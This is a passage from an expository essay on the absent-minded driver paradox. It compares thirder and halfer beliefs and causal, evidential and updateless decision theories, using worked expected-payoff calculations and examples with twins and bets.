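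Thirding follows from the *self-indication assumption*, which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more instances observing what the agent observes. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. A thirder therefore weights the exits 1 to 2/3, which gives probabilities of 3/5 for being at the first and 2/5 for being at the second.

| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
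|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing past the first exit has an expected payoff of 2 if the driver tosses the coin again at the second, which gets him home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3. Exiting and continuing are equally good before the toss. They remain equally good after it, because the coin is as likely to land "continue" at one exit as at the other, so the result gives him no evidence about which exit he is at. He therefore has no reason to depart from the result.

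The 1.6 looks suspicious because he expected only 4/3 in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with observing that he would accept 4/3 in the bar to give up the trip but would refuse the same offer at an exit, even though he always knew he would reach one. The expectation rises because thirders average over arrivals at an exit rather than over trips. Trips on which he passes the first exit pay more on average, and they count twice because they include two arrivals.

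### What he can change from there

The driver's indifference depends on the assumption that he controls only what he does now. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended that assumption in a reply to the original paper, arguing that a driver at one intersection cannot determine what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answered that it is just as mysterious for him to expect to change his mind only once, when the same circumstances will recur.

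Suppose instead that he can change his policy for this exit and any later one. With a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit, a new probability q of continuing seems to be worth

(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8. But a driver who reasons this way would have done so at the first exit too, so he would have been using q = 1/3 from the start, and that policy is worth only 1.

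Piccione and Rubinstein turn this into a test. A computer program calculates the driver's policy, then prompts him to type Y to carry it out or N to replace it with some other probability of continuing. If the policy is to continue with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, he will think he gains 0.2 by typing N, provided he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. The only policy that always passes is to continue with probability 4/9, although its ex ante value is about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the 2/3 policy. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise a different test that the 4/9 policy fails.

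*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also considers whether the driver might have reason to renege, and concludes that he only appears to. That conclusion holds if he controls only a single act, or if he controls his whole policy. It fails if he takes his present reasoning to determine what he does later but not what he did earlier, even though he reasons the same way at both exits.

### Why every best policy passes the single-act test

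The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 is an instance of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, whatever the payoffs and however many observations there are, an agent with an ex ante optimal policy and thirder beliefs about where she is cannot raise her expected payoff by changing her action on one occasion while following the policy on all others. This holds for every observation she might receive and every action the policy sometimes takes on it.

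The proof considers a small change to the policy. On observation x, the agent moves a tiny probability ε from action a to action b, and she does so wherever x occurs. Write V(h, a) for her expected payoff if she takes action a on occasion h and follows the original policy otherwise. If ε is small enough, the ex ante value changes by approximately

ε × Sum over h of P(h) × [V(h, b) − V(h, a)],

where h runs over the occasions on which she observes x, and P(h) is the probability of reaching h. The approximation ignores histories in which the change affects two draws at once, because their probability is proportional to ε².

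The weights P(h) can add up to more than 1, since one history may contain several of these occasions. Dividing them by their total gives the thirder's probabilities, so the sum is positive exactly when b looks better than a to an agent who has observed x and considers a single act. In that case, a small enough shift toward b would raise the ex ante value, so the original policy was not the best one.

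In the driver's case, continuing instead of exiting gains 2 at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. He reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3, so the expected gain and loss cancel.

The same thing happens with copies who want the same result. When exactly one of 20 must act, the best policy is for each to act with probability 1/20. If a copy draws "act" and obeys, she succeeds when none of the other 19 acts, which has probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 37.7%. If she defies the draw, she succeeds when exactly one of the others acts, which also has probability of about 37.7%.

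If she is indifferent, she has no reason either to obey the draw or to disobey it. Joyce describes an agent in such an equilibrium as merely "picking", since she sees no advantage in one act over another. But a driver who always picked "continue" would get 1, and one who always picked "exit" would get 0. Both acts are worth 1.6 only if he keeps tossing the coin. Schwarz (2008), in the draft *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that if the driver is sure he would continue with probability 2/3, every option is equally good and he should be just as indifferent at any exit, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he would use that probability. Comparing policies gives him a reason to obey the coin, because obeying it at every exit is worth 4/3, more than any other policy.

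### Policies that pass without being best

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the driver gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. His best policy is always to continue, which gets him 2. But if his policy is always to exit, then on reaching an exit he is sure that it is the first. If he continues just this once, he will leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1. He therefore exits, so his policy passes the test even though it is not the best one.

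With these payoffs, the ex ante value is 1 − p + 2p², and three policies pass.

| Probability of continuing | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The policy in the middle is the worst, yet a driver who follows it and considers changing one act at a time finds no improvement. As in the choice between $10 and $20, small changes in p give a driver at p = 0 no reason to leave it, so the driver has to consider continuing at both exits.

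Treating the driver's two decisions as moves by separate players can also produce an equilibrium he cannot use. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to model him as two agents who are equally likely to reach the first exit. With the original payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because they get home if the agent who continues reaches the first exit. But to use this equilibrium, the driver would need to know at each exit which agent he is, and nothing he observes distinguishes them.

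### Shared goals and selfish goals

The proof assumes that every instance cares about the same payoff. The driver's instances do, because they all want the same trip to end well. A simulation also shares the real agent's goal if it cares what happens to her. Selfish twins in a prisoner's dilemma don't share a goal, since each wants a high payoff for herself.

The 5-2-1-0 game shows what difference this makes. Suppose first that both twins care about their combined payoff. It is 4 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. This is twice the average payoff per twin in each case, so the best probability of cooperating is still 3/4. If the agent's coin lands "cooperate" and she holds her twin's policy fixed, she expects

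(3/4) × 4 + (1/4) × 5 = 4.25 from cooperating, and
(3/4) × 5 + (1/4) × 2 = 4.25 from defecting.

If she cares only about herself, she expects

(3/4) × 2 + (1/4) × 0 = 1.5 from cooperating, and
(3/4) × 5 + (1/4) × 1 = 4 from defecting.

If the coin landed "cooperate" and she defected anyway, she would gain 2.5 and her twin would lose 2.5. An agent with shared goals counts both and is indifferent. A selfish agent counts only her own gain, so she is tempted to defy the coin whenever it lands "cooperate" but never when it lands "defect".

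The selfish agent can still have a reason to obey if she sees obeying as part of the policy she shares with her twin. At p = 3/4, a small rise in her probability of cooperating lowers her expected payoff by 2.5 per unit of probability through her own act and raises it by the same amount through her twin's. Anyone who rejects the link between the two policies will count only the loss and think she should defect. Beliefs about her location won't change that, because she already knows which twin she is.

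UDT's advice requires much weaker assumptions when agents have common goals. If they all follow the policy with the highest expected utility, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so none has an incentive to deviate. Each agent needs only to expect that the others will find the same policy, and doesn't have to prove that they run the same code. This argument doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because the players value the same outcome differently. A player who cooperates there needs assurance that the other's choice is tied to her own.

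Even when agents share the same goals, an agent's best choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two players each press one of two buttons. If both press the first, each gets $100. If both press the second, each gets $200. Otherwise they get nothing. Under UDT, both should press the second. But a player convinced that the other will press the first should press it too, so both pressing the first is also an equilibrium, as "always exit" was for the driver.

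### Schwarz's four solutions

The driver's indifference also depended on thirding. A halfer gives probability 1/3 to a trip on which he leaves at the first exit and 2/3 to a trip on which he reaches both. He divides the 2/3 equally between the two exits, so he thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. If he has decided to toss the coin at every exit, exiting now looks worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue whatever the coin shows.

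In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) argues that each combination of halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT gives a different solution. The calculations for the following table are in the 2008 draft and Schwarz's blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*.

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Continue with probability of about 0.53 | Continue with probability 2/3 |
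| **CDT** | 2/3 is an equilibrium, where every option looks equally good | No coin is stable |

An EDT driver takes his choice of p as evidence that he uses p at every exit. If he is a halfer, he divides the probability of each trip among the exits on it, evaluates p at each, and adds the results up again. The division cancels out, leaving the ex ante value, 4p − 3p². If he is a thirder, he counts the payoff twice on any trip with two exits, and divides by 1 + p, the average number of exits per trip. He then maximizes

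(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at p ≈ 0.53, where it is about 1.67. The ex ante value of this policy is only about 1.28.

CDT with halfing is the oddest combination. Schwarz shows in the blog post that whichever coin the driver has decided to toss, he would prefer either exiting outright or continuing outright to tossing it. Here, continuing looks worth 5/3, while tossing the 2/3 coin looks worth 4/3, the same as exiting, rather than something in between as one would expect. This happens because a halfer treats being at the first exit as evidence that the coin will make him exit there. Supposing he is at the first exit, he gives "continue" a probability of 1/2, even though he knows that its objective chance is 2/3.

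The probabilities in a mixed strategy may describe a coin the agent decides to use or her uncertainty about what she will do. According to *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2023), Schwarz first considers a CDT driver who has no coin, and finds that deliberation may leave him undecided. Exiting and continuing then look equally good at a cut-off probability of either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on an assumption about uniformity. A halfer who is sure that he would act the same way at both exits gets 4/5, because exiting is worth 2x and continuing is worth 4 − 3x, where x is his probability that he is a driver who continues. For this driver, being undecided can be stable even though no decision to toss a coin is. Advice to adopt a mixed strategy is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the probabilities describe a coin or the agent's uncertainty.

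Tewolde and colleagues base their equilibrium concepts on generalized forms of the two combinations that permit p = 2/3, EDT with halfing and CDT with thirding. A simple bet shows why each pair belongs together. A fair coin determines whether an agent faces a situation once or twice, and she can't tell the occasions apart. Each time, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the only occasion and costs her $1 if there are two. Always accepting has an ex ante value of ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2 = −$0.45.

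| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | −$0.97 | −$0.45 |
| **CDT** | −$0.30 | +$0.05 |

The CDT halfer accepts, because she considers one bet at a time and thinks there is an even chance that this is the only one. Piccione and Rubinstein use this example to warn that halfers are open to a kind of money pump. The EDT halfer refuses because she realizes that she would lose twice. The EDT thirder also refuses, but because she counts the second loss in both her beliefs and her choice, she would refuse even if the prize were $3, when always accepting would gain her $0.50 on average.

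Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential agents accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, whether they are halfers or thirders. Pairing EDT with halfing matches the ex ante value when an agent's act is evidence only about instances that observe the same thing. That condition can fail, because two situations can look different and still be so alike that the agent would reason the same way in both.

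Halfing remains disputed. In Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but it falls below 1/2 when she learns that she has been woken today. Ackermans derives this using only principles that one school of halfers accepts. An updateless agent doesn't need to settle the dispute, since the ex ante value doesn't depend on where she thinks she is.

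### Objections to following the earlier plan

Milano and Perea argue that the driver does learn something at an exit. They divide the trip into two periods. If he left at the first exit, he is already on the wrong road in the second period and sees no exit. Seeing an exit therefore rules out that possibility, which was open in the bar. Updating on this leads them to a probability of about 0.53, the same as for an EDT thirder. They also show that one bet made in the bar and another repeated at every exit can guarantee a loss for a driver who updates differently.

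They also consider a driver who could bind himself in advance. In the bar he would choose 2/3, but he would regret it at an exit. If he bound himself to 0.53, he would be choosing a plan he thinks inferior at the time. They conclude that neither commitment seems rational.

The updateless reply is that, over many trips, drivers who use 2/3 average about 1.33, while drivers who use 0.53 average about 1.28. Counting a trip twice when the driver reaches both exits is correct for a bet that someone settles at every exit, but the driver receives only one payoff per trip. Schwarz's draft notes that someone could exploit a driver who changes his mind by charging him to switch coins. Milano and Perea are more convincing when they criticize the assumption that the driver could change one decision and leave the other as it was. Both decisions come from the same person reasoning in the same way, so it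 is natural to think they would change together. An FDT agent would agree, but would apply this to the first exit as well as the second, and return to 2/3.

Once the selfish twin's coin has landed "cooperate", she has one act to perform, and she should cooperate under UDT but defect under CDT. The two theories therefore conflict in her case, even though UDT evaluates policies while CDT and EDT evaluate acts. A more conciliatory view, that this difference leaves nothing to dispute, is nearly true for the driver with a 2/3 coin, since CDT with thirding permits whatever the coin shows.

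UDT also requires a prior that the agent's present beliefs don't determine, whereas a CDT or EDT agent can work from the beliefs she has when she acts. With an ordinary coin, the prior seems easy to choose, because before the toss the agent gave "cooperate" a probability of 3/4. But suppose her coin is a pseudorandom generator and her prior already includes the seed and the arithmetic. She then knows from the start that her own result is "cooperate", while her twin's is still uncertain. Under this prior, obeying the draw is worth 1.5 to her, and always cooperating is worth 2. To find obedience best, she has to evaluate it as if she didn't yet know her own draw. It is not obvious how an agent who could always have computed the draw should decide what to count as unknown.
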